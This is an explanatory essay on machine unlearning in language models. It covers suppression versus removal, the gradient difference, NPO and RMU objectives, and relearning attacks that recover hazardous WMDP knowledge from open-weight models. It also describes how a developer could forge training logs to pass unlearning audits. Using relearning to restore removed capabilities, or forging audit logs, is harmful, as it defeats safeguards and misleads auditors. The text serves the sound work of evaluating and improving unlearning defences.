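# Can Fine-Tuning Remove Knowledge from a Trained Language Model, or Only Suppress It?

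## What unlearning does to a trained model

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained model lose something it has learned, without training a new model from scratch. In a large language model, the target may be one person's address, the text of a novel, or a whole field such as the engineering of viruses. Most methods give the finished model a short extra round of training, after which it stops producing the unwanted answers. But anyone who can fine-tune the model can usually bring the answers back with another short round of training. Some researchers blame the methods tried so far, while others think that no change requiring little compute could do better once a network has learned the material.

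A language model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. The model learns that Paris is the capital of France because the text contains thousands of sentences that are easier to predict if "the capital of France is" raises the probability of "Paris". *The Future of Facts* reviews evidence that such associations are stored mainly in certain layers of the network, but each layer contains many weights, and those that help with Paris also help with Rome, French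 grammar and much else.

Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training from the pretrained weights, on a much smaller dataset. It often changes a model's access to knowledge more than the knowledge it stores. According to the studies collected in *The Future of Facts* (2026), models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, which may mostly teach them to extract what they learned in pretraining. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) starts from the related puzzle that fine-tuning on some facts can unlock others the model saw only in pretraining. If fine-tuning can make a fact accessible without supplying it, it may also be able to make a fact inaccessible without deleting it.

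The reasons for wanting a model to unlearn something include law and safety. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the erasure of their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, cites both. On the safety side, a model that has learned enough virology might help someone build a weapon, and clever prompts can get around training that teaches a model to refuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed removing the hazardous knowledge itself. To measure progress, it introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which has 3,668 questions in the paper's conference version. Retraining without the unwanted text would serve all these purposes,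 but it would require another pretraining run.

How thorough unlearning must be depends on its purpose. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) judge that stopping the output is enough for copyrighted text, since the typical adversary can only send queries. For hazardous knowledge, they want the model to be equivalent to one that never saw the data, and none of the method families in their survey, which runs to mid-2026, achieves this. Open-weight models are the demanding case because anyone may download and modify them, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and gives users access through a service.

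### Suppression and removal

Suppose a developer wants a model to lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The developer first collects a *forget set*, which contains statements of the fact, questions about it, and passages that assume it. A *retain set* holds examples of what the model should keep, such as other capitals, recipes and computer code. Ideally, the resulting model would match an *oracle model*, which has the same architecture and training but was never exposed to the unwanted data. The oracle could still answer questions about France. It might guess that the capital is Lyon, or it might guess Paris because so many other sentences mention the city, so a model that refuses every question about France does not match it.

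*Suppression* means that the model stops producing the fact while its weights still hold it. *Removal* means, roughly, that the weights no longer carry the information, so no method can recover it from them. Simply quizzing the model cannot distinguish the two. The same ambiguity affects studies of ordinary pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models keep learning and forgetting facts as pretraining proceeds, but it counts a fact as forgotten when the model can no longer recall it, which could reflect either suppression or removal.

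A *relearning test* goes further by fine-tuning the unlearned model on related data and measuring how fast the lost knowledge returns. In the running example, we could train the model on the capitals of Italy, Spain and Japan, then ask about France. If the model answers "Paris", it did not learn that from the new data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses a harsher version, in which the attacker fine-tunes on the forget set itself at several learning rates and keeps the best result. Any model, including the oracle, will eventually learn the fact this way, so the useful measure is how fast the unlearned model learns it compared with the oracle.

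*Tamper resistance* is the amount of such fine-tuning needed to restore, or teach, the unwanted knowledge. *DETER* (2026) measures it by counting how many tokens of biomedical text from PubMed a model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered baseline.

### Removing a capability, deleting a data point

These definitions fit attempts to remove a capability, but the word "unlearning" also covers a different problem, privacy. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by the retrained model each one imitates. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full corpus and $S$ the forget set, and let $S^{\text{full}}$ contain every example of the concept in the corpus, including those outside $S$. In the paper's terms, *untraining* aims at $A(D \setminus S)$, the model that would have resulted without the particular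 examples in $S$, while *unlearning* aims at $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, the model that would have resulted without the concept.

Suppose a travel blogger wrote that Paris is the capital of France and now wants the post removed from the training data. A model retrained without the post would still answer "Paris" because many other pages state the fact, so untraining requires almost no change to the model. Removing the model's knowledge of France's capital requires a far larger change. The two goals require the same change only when the forget set contains every instance of the fact, as it might for a home address that appeared on a single page.

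Privacy requests and attempts to remove knowledge also call for different tests. A membership inference attack tests whether a given text was in the training data, which suits a privacy request. But Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model can pass that test on every item in the forget set and still have the knowledge those items represent.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, draw a similar distinction but apply the term to the other side of it. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a specified dataset, and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They object partly because a capability has unclear boundaries. For example, they ask whether a model that must lose "Paris is the capital of France" must also lose "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France". Their other example is a model trained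 on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. Blocking its answers to those exact problems would leave any general skill it had learned from the solutions, whereas retraining without them would not.

The argument about relearning is mainly about capabilities, so Lee and colleagues treat the forget set as a curated sample of unwanted abilities and the retain set as a curated sample of wanted ones. Neither sample has to come from the original corpus.

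### Three standard objectives

An unlearning method needs an *objective*, the loss function that its fine-tuning minimises. The simplest in wide use is gradient difference. Write $L(S,\theta)$ for the average negative log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct tokens in a dataset $S$, which is just the ordinary training loss. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models must forget some of 200 invented authors, states the objective as

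$$L_{\text{diff}}(\theta) = -L(S_{\text{forget}},\theta) + L(S_{\text{retain}},\theta).$$

The minus sign reverses training on the forget set, so each step makes "Paris" less likely after "the capital of France is", while the retain term keeps "Rome" likely after "the capital of Italy is". The formula doesn't specify which words should gain the probability that "Paris" loses. The formula also has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

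Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced a common failure to that missing floor. Under gradient ascent, which is the forget term alone, an example that the model has already stopped predicting goes on pushing the weights with nearly constant force. The model soon produces gibberish on everything. Their replacement, negative preference optimisation (NPO), works with a ratio $r$: the current model's probability for the unwanted answer, divided by the original model's probability for the same answer. With a positive constant $\beta$ chosen in advance, the loss is

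$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big].$$

NPO still pushes the unwanted answer's probability down, but less strongly as that probability falls. Its gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. At the start, $r$ and the weight are both 1. With $\beta = 1$, once the probability of "Paris" has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the weight is about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic-regression model, the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

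When the task was to forget 10% of the invented authors, NPO with an added retain loss was the only tested method that kept general performance largely intact and produced a model that a statistical test could not distinguish from the retrained one. The test compares outputs, so a model that merely suppresses the facts could pass it. The feature that keeps NPO stable also makes it almost stop changing the weights once the answer has become improbable.

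Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, works on the numbers inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the layer's activations. RMU picks one layer and draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. With $M_\theta(t)$ for the updated model's activations at token $t$ and $M_0(t)$ for the original model's, the objective is

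$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term of RMU's loss is a squared error that pushes the activations on forget text toward a single vector, with an arbitrary direction and a length set by $c$, so that later layers cannot use them. The second is a squared error, weighted by $\alpha$, that keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

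On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although it dropped sharply on the virology and computer security parts. Li and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations. The probes did barely better than chance, and the researchers concluded that RMU does more than hide the information.

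Ren and colleagues nevertheless classify RMU as a method that aims only to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods that aim to remove it. The probe result is weak evidence that RMU removes knowledge. RMU scrambles activations by design, so a probe could fail on them even if fine-tuning could unscramble them. When Lee and colleagues ran relearning tests on their own small models, those unlearned with RMU or gradient difference recovered quickly.

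### Three claims about why knowledge returns

The common unlearning methods do badly, and hardly anyone in the dispute defends them. People disagree about why they do badly, and often conflate three explanations that need to be tested with different evidence.

Suppression may be inherent to objectives defined on outputs. The best evidence is an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who pretrained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Fine-tuning on Korean restored the bilingual model's ability much faster than it taught Korean to the oracle. If a model can relearn a capability this quickly even after nearly matching the outputs of a model that never had it, a better output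 loss seems unlikely to help.

But in another arm of the same experiment, a network with random starting weights, trained on the same oracle outputs with the same loss, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Only the starting weights differed between the two arms, so the loss cannot be the whole explanation. At most, the result is evidence against output objectives applied to weights that already encode the capability. It does not show whether an objective on internal activations would do better from the same starting weights.

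A broader claim is that any low-compute edit starting from the trained weights will fail to remove knowledge, whatever the loss. Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, defends it in a post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. On this view, a network relies on shared structure that supports many behaviours, rather than a separate module for Korean or for capitals, and real removal takes compute in proportion to how much of that structure has to change. Lee writes that existing methods do not achieve efficient, robust unlearning and adds, "I suspect that no method will". This is a conjecture about methods nobody has invented yet, and Lee acknowledges that its central assumption has consistent empirical support but no formal argument behind it.

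The most sweeping version of the claim is that all training after pretraining can only suppress knowledge. *DETER* makes the narrower claim that existing post-training methods are often brittle. In the post, Lee makes an exception for damaging the network enough and then restoring its wanted behaviour by *distillation*, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. In the paper, the strongest setting of that procedure matched the relearning resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim about all later training, but it is consistent with the claim about edits that use little compute.

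In *RepSelect*, Sondej (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods fail because they edit representations that the forget and retain data share, which are also the ones a fine-tuning attacker recovers. Sondej's method also edits the trained weights, but it removes the dominant shared directions from each gradient before applying the update. After relearning, the probability of the unwanted answers had dropped 4 to 40 times as much as under five standard methods, including NPO and RMU. That is a large improvement, but over methods that nearly everyone agrees are weak. To refute the claim that low-compute edits only suppress knowledge, an edited model would have to relearn about as slowly as an oracle model trained without the forget data, and the edit would have to take a small fraction of the compute needed for retraining.

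## How removal is tested, and what final weights cannot prove

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the definition of removal precise enough to test. The test needs a question with two plausible answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 (the correct answer) or 1949. In an imagined second world, the correct answer is 1949 and all the training text agrees. A developer trains a model in each world and applies the same unlearning method to both. If the method removes the fact, the two sets of weights should differ only through the ordinary randomness of training, and someone who sees one set should be unable to tell which world it came from.

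Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, which depend on $Y$, and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the weights reduces our uncertainty about the answer.

A fair yes-or-no question starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose an attacker who studies the unlearned weights names the right year 90% of the time. The uncertainty that remains is then at most

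$$H(0.9) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the weights must still hold at least 0.53 bits about the answer. They may hold more, since a cleverer attacker might do better. An attacker who is right 50% of the time gives a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with removal but also with the whole bit sitting in the weights in a form that this attacker could not read.

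Nobody trains models in parallel worlds, of course. In practice, accuracy over many unrelated questions stands in for the attacker's success rate on one.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger call their test "retraining on T", or RTT. It starts with facts that the model has learned and that give no information about one another. The evaluator splits them at random into two groups, T and V, and applies the unlearning method to both. An attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T alone, and the evaluator tests it on V.

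For example, T might include the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and V the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Training on the first fact teaches the model nothing about the second, so if the model can then give Pac-Man's release year, the year must have been in its weights all along. The attack may work because an unlearning method may only have taught the model a general habit of not giving such answers, and training on T can break that habit for V as well.

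The split also addresses a common complaint about relearning tests. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that fine-tuning attacks can put new information into a model, so the test ends up measuring what the attack taught. Because the facts are independent, the attacker can train on hundreds of examples without teaching the model the test answers.

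The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and four datasets. Each dataset had five splits of 157 questions. Four splits (628 questions) served as T and one as V. Three of the datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP. Deeb and Roger cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 to avoid pairs that tested the same fact. The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, gave invented people random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

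The researchers tried gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, the model could lose at most 5% of its accuracy on retained knowledge under each method. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing only one format. For the attack, they tried six learning rates for six epochs (passes through T) and kept the best score.

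On all three pretrained datasets, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent this. On the dataset of years, the removed dates were still recoverable even when RMU cut accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep to 25%.

The attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, even though they had had little success with linear probes.

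The results were different on Random Birthdays. RMU again failed, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the attack recovered less than 35% of the original model's accuracy. This is close to no recovery, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after retraining on T, mostly by guessing among four options. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which further fine-tuning can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks that test the removal of facts inserted by fine-tuning, such as TOFU with its invented authors, will make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretrained knowledge. The evidence for this comes from a single dataset, and a small error in that dataset was enough to change the result. An earlier version accidentally contained a few duplicate names with different birth years, and the attack did recover the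 information until the mistake was corrected.

The 88% figure describes methods available in 2024. Relearning has remained a problem since then. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies consistently find a small amount of related data is enough to restore a significant part of the lost knowledge. But some newer methods fail less badly than others, and comparing them requires some care in interpreting the score.

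*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), which applied RTT to a newer method, reports recovery as accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it. By this measure, a model that goes from 60% to 65% recovers less than one that goes from 25% to 40%, even though it ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by saving the model after every epoch of unlearning, attacking each saved copy, and comparing copies that had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts before the attack. In these comparisons, adding the paper's own method, MCU, to an existing one consistently lowered accuracy after the attack. So an unlearning method can do better on RTT without starting from a lower score, but a lower score after one attack still doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

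### What a failed attack leaves open

If the facts in T and V are independent, successful recovery proves that the model still had the knowledge. A failed attack proves much less, because the attack may have been too weak.

To find out how well their test could detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained some. They trained only the first half of its layers on the random birthdays, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, so the facts had to still be in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but was 82% on other birthdays of the same kind. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%. This is good evidence that RTT can recover facts that have been hidden fairly selectively, at least in a model built for the purpose.

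The test would probably miss some other kinds of suppression. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring the fact about Juan Carlos would not restore the one about Pac-Man. A method may also make fine-tuning harder without removing anything. When Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, they tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than usual, and recovered as much as they could have from the original model. An evaluator who tried fewer settings might have wrongly concluded that RepNoise had removed the knowledge.

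The choice of retraining text matters too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared text that resembled the forgotten passages in sentence structure with text that resembled the test questions but drew its content from unrelated fields. The text with similar sentence structure brought back much more of the lost knowledge. An attacker who retrains on poorly chosen text could therefore fail even when the knowledge is intact.

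Tests can also overstate what survived if they lack an oracle for comparison. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives an oracle the same retraining as the unlearned models. It studies knowledge graph embeddings, small models that represent facts such as "Paris, capital of, France" as relations between vectors. The oracle regains some of the deleted facts because the remaining ones imply them, so the main score counts only gains beyond the oracle's. The evaluators also choose the most damaging of 48 attack settings on one half of a sample of 1,000 deleted facts, then report the result on the other half. Deeb and Roger instead picked the best learning rate and epoch using the same questions on which they reported accuracy. This probably makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is, although the original model received the same advantage.

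Knowledge graph embeddings take far less compute to retrain than large language models. Shankar and colleagues call retraining modern language models without the forget set computationally infeasible, so most evaluations compare methods with one another and rely on proxies.

Capabilities are also hard to test this way because they do not divide into independent facts. If the goal is to remove the ability to write computer code, any sample of code large enough to serve as T will also teach the model something useful for V. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test does not cover such cases. An evaluator can still compare the model's relearning speed with an oracle's, as Lee and colleagues did for Korean, but only at a scale where training the oracle is affordable.

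### The same weights from different data

Since attacks can miss hidden knowledge, we might inspect the weights directly. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) studied one way to do this for the deletion of a single data point, which is to retrain the model without that point and measure the distance between its weights and those of the unlearned model. They recognised that anyone who has the retrained model could use it and skip the unlearning. They also recognised that retraining twice on the same data, in the same order, can produce different weights, because hardware rounds calculations differently from run to run.

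Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They argued that the same weights can arise with or without a given data point, so nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer used it.

At each training step, the developer takes a small batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one, which determines the direction and size of the weight change, and updates the weights using the average gradient. Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 2.0, and a learning rate of 0.1. If a batch contains a travel blogger's post with a gradient of 4 and another page with a gradient of 2, the average is 3, and the weight moves to 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. A different batch of two unrelated pages, with gradients of 1 and 5, has the same average and also moves the weight to 1.7. So we can't tell from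 the final weight whether the blogger's post was in the batch.

A dishonest developer could exploit this. Suppose the blogger asks for deletion, and an auditor asks the developer for a training log, which lists the weights saved at each step and the batch used to produce the next weights. The auditor repeats the steps and accepts the log if the recomputed weights match the saved ones to within a small tolerance. The developer keeps every saved weight and replaces only the batches that contained the post. If the replacements have nearly the same average gradients, the auditor accepts the log even though the model has not changed. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

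For a real network, the average gradient has one component for every weight, so an exact match is far harder to find than in the example. Large batches make approximate matches easier. If the gradients of individual examples have mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$ (summed over all the weights), the average gradient $\bar g$ of a batch of $b$ independent examples satisfies

$$P\big(\lVert \bar g-\mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon\big)\le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

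With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a batch of 1,000 examples strays from the mean by $\varepsilon$ or more at most 10% of the time, and a batch of 100,000 at most 0.1% of the time. Two batches that both stay within $\varepsilon$ of the mean lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so big batches from the same source push the weights in nearly the same direction, whichever examples they contain.

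Thudi and colleagues tried the attack on LeNet-5, a small network trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They sampled many batches without the unwanted image and chose the one that best reproduced the original step. The recomputed weights differed from the saved ones by less than $10^{-4}$, and by about $10^{-6}$ when batches held 1,000 images. Even when the replacements came from a pool of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. They concluded that a claim of unlearning makes sense only as a claim about the procedure, and that an auditor has to check the procedure.

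The mutual-information definition supports the same conclusion. It describes what an unlearning method would produce if the answer were different, so it applies to the method and the range of possible answers. A single finished set of weights is a fixed list of numbers and has no mutual information with anything. We can still show that a particular model contains a body of facts by extracting dozens of unguessable dates from it, since nobody could do that by luck, but no comparable observation shows that the facts are absent.

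### Catching a forged log

How easily a forger could fool a careful auditor depends heavily on how much error the auditor tolerates. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given training step. The conditions take little computation to check, and they held at every step the researchers sampled, including steps that the earlier method had classified as forgeable. The results don't conflict, because the earlier method allows a small error and the new conditions rule out only exact matches. The researchers also found that small errors grow as training continues, until the final models differ noticeably.

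An auditor cannot always insist on exact matches, though, since an honest developer's log will contain rounding errors too. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these errors in four small models, with up to 5.7 million parameters, and compared them with the errors produced by the known forging attacks. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error in the forged step was at least 10,000 times the largest error in an honest developer's log at the usual numerical precision. With bfloat16, a coarser number format, it was still about 100 times as large.

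Replacing one example in a large batch was sometimes much easier. In bfloat16, the forgery error could be as small as the honest error. But success varied during training. Early on, an example may contribute a lot to the gradient. Once the model fits it well, it contributes little and a substitute is easy to find. A developer who used the blogger's post in every epoch would have to forge the early steps too.

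Setting the tolerance is still hard. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who repeats LeNet training steps on one model of graphics processor, sees errors of about $10^{-8}$, and adopts that as the limit. An honest developer who trained on a different processor could produce errors of $10^{-6}$ and fail the audit. The best forgeries that Thudi and colleagues reported for the same kind of network had errors of about that size, so a limit loose enough to pass the honest developer might also pass a forger.

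Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common suitable replacements are. They proved, under some smoothness assumptions, that the volume of data points whose gradients match a target to within $\varepsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of a data point, and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r$ were 20 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, the factor would be $10^{-20}$. A forger would therefore have to use very unusual data, which Dixit and colleagues suggest an auditor could find by running statistical tests on the claimed batches.

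This helps against forgers who make up data or hope to find a match by chance. It helps less when the training data already contains near-copies of the item, as web text often does. A statistical test would not flag a copy of the blogger's post from another site as unusual.

Cryptography can limit the developer's choice of training batches. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the model. A proof alone does not prevent forging, because the developer could train correctly on carefully chosen batches. The system therefore selects batches using random numbers that the developer cannot control and others can check. With 1,024 examples and batches of 10, this reduces the developer's options from about $3\times10^{23}$ possible batches to the 103 drawn at random in each epoch.

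Near-copies remain a problem here too. The system can flag examples whose gradients closely resemble those of the deleted example, but removing them might mean deleting data that belongs to somebody else. The method is also a long way from practical for language models. Wang and colleagues tested it on single training steps of a neural network with four inputs and four hidden neurons. Proving one step with 50 examples took just under a second, and the time grows in proportion to the number of steps. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise judge that the heavy computation required by cryptographic proofs and secure hardware is a significant obstacle to their use.

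### What carries over to capabilities

All of this work on forging assumes that a provider has a reason to lie about whether it used particular data. That is a real concern with privacy requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, designed procedures that let a provider pass both main types of verification while keeping the information it claimed to have unlearned. But a developer who wants to know whether RMU removed virology from its own model has no reason to lie, and its problem is that its attacks may be too weak to recover knowledge that remains.

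The forging argument is also much less persuasive for a whole capability. Suppose a developer trained a model on English and Korean, and now claims to have used only English. To forge the log, the developer would have to find English batches that reproduce the effect of every batch containing Korean. The averaging argument assumes that the original and replacement examples come from the same distribution, but Korean and English text do not. Suliman and colleagues also found that forgeries quickly get worse as the share of the batch that needs replacing grows. If the model writes fluent Korean, users can see that it has the capability, whatever the log contains.

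Conversely, a genuine log may not show whether the model has the capability. Proof that the developer left out every document on a list would establish only what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. The model might still have learned the same virology from papers not on the list.

The limit on what can be proved from the final weights does carry over. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and claims to have removed its knowledge of virology. Someone who downloads the model can disprove the claim by recovering that knowledge. If the attack fails, they have learned only that this attack, with this data and this much compute, was not enough.

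## The argument that small weight updates cannot erase pretrained knowledge

Successful attacks show that particular unlearning methods failed. To conclude that methods nobody has tried yet will fail too, we need a reason to think that a pretrained network resists cheap deletion. Bruce Lee offers one in the post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, which Lee presents as a personal, intuition-heavy account and not as the view of the whole team behind the distillation paper. The argument runs as follows:

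1. Pretraining spreads a capability over weights that also serve many other uses.
2. Cheap unlearning moves those weights only a little.
3. The structure it leaves in place is enough to rebuild the capability.
4. A short fine-tune therefore restores it.

Lee uses the idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary of a dataset that keeps everything relevant to some question. On this view, the trained weights summarise whatever in the training text helped the network predict the next token. Training does nothing to keep Korean separate from English. A feature that tracks whether a sentence is a question, for example, would help with both, so a developer who wants to delete Korean has to rework features that the model also uses for English. Lee sees no reason to expect this to be easy.

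A short unlearning run leaves most of these features alone and cuts their connection to the unwanted output. An attacker's fine-tuning could then lower the loss either by rebuilding the capability from scratch or by reconnecting the surviving features. Lee expects the optimiser to reconnect them because that is the shorter route, but admits to having no formal argument for this step.

If the step holds, a method that is robust and needs little compute may not exist. Lee even writes that "the goal itself may be incoherent", but allows for an exception if frontier models ever become truly sparse and fully interpretable.

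### Relearning with two weights

The smallest network in which this can happen has two weights in a row. It multiplies an input $x$ by $w_1$ and the result by $w_2$, so its output is $w_2w_1x$. Suppose the capability is to return the input unchanged. With a single training example, $x=1$, and half the squared error as the loss,

$$L=\tfrac12\,(w_2w_1-1)^2,$$

one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 adds $0.5\,(1-w_2w_1)\,w_2$ to $w_1$ and $0.5\,(1-w_2w_1)\,w_1$ to $w_2$. Each weight therefore moves in proportion to the size of the other one.

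Suppose pretraining ended at $(w_1,w_2)=(1,1)$, and a low-compute unlearning method then set $w_2$ to zero. The model at (1, 0) outputs 0. The first step of relearning leaves $w_1$ at 1 and raises $w_2$ to 0.5, so the output rises to 0.5. A model that never learned the task might start from small weights such as (0.1, 0.1), with an output of 0.01. One step raises both weights to about 0.15 and the output to about 0.02. The unlearned model's output passes 0.99 on the third step, and the other model's on the eighth.

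This is an illustration, not evidence, because the result depends entirely on the choice of starting points. It also leaves out what makes a thorough edit difficult in Lee's argument. The distance from (1, 1) to (0.1, 0.1) is about 1.27, hardly more than the distance of 1 from (1, 1) to (1, 0), so in this network a thorough edit changes the weights by about as much as a shallow one. The thorough edit would become difficult only if $w_1$ also fed other outputs that the developer wanted to keep.

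### Matching an oracle's outputs

In their English and Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues did unlearning by training the model to match the predictions of a real oracle, the most accurate target an output loss can have. They call this oracle matching and also ran it on arithmetic.

For the language version, they trained scaled-down copies of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with about 100 million parameters each. They trained the reference model on about a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on only the English. For the arithmetic version, they used models with about 300 million parameters. They trained the reference model on equations and short word problems covering all four operations, mixed with English text. The oracle's training data covered only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division.

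The researchers then trained a student to copy the oracle. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions agree:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{oracle}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{student}})=\sum_v p_{\text{oracle}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The training text was the full pretraining mixture, including the Korean, so the student learned to predict Korean as badly as the oracle did. The divergence fell almost to zero whether the student started from the reference model's weights or from random ones.

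Finally, the researchers retrained both students and the oracle on the forget data for 500 steps. In the language setting, this was about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the reference model had seen in pretraining. They tried ten learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, tested the models every five steps, and took the attacker's best result at each point. In both settings and at every learning rate, the student that started from the reference weights recovered much faster than the other student and the oracle.

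The matching stage involved a lot of training. In the language setting it took one full pass over the pretraining mixture, at the same peak learning rate as pretraining, and in the arithmetic setting it took 1,000 steps, as many as pretraining. If knowledge of Korean survived that much training on outputs, a few hundred steps of a cruder output loss are unlikely to remove it. But the student with random starting weights had the same amount of training and did resist relearning, so a shortage of compute cannot explain why the other student did not.

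The experiment therefore supports the claim about output objectives, but it doesn't test Lee's broader conclusion about every low-compute edit. The models were also small, and Korean made up half of the reference model's training text. The result may not carry over to a few hundred facts about pathogens, which would be a far smaller part of what a large model learns.

### How much a short edit changes

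The claim that unlearning that takes little compute leaves the structure alone needs separate evidence, because the relearning curves do not show how far the weights moved. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides some from networks small enough for a person to read. Each network had two layers and learned to recognise whether a list of true-or-false inputs satisfied at least one of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer, where a neuron that detects a clause has large positive weights on exactly the inputs in that clause.

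The researchers used gradient ascent to erase one clause, so that the network stopped detecting it but still detected the others. They then compared each neuron's weights on the clause before and after erasure, using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. For the neurons that detect clauses, the distance rounded to 0.000. Fine-tuning on examples of the erased clause restored detection to 80% in a median of seven epochs. Fine-tuning only on the other clauses also restored it within 60 epochs in 46% of cases, even though those clauses shared no inputs with the erased one.

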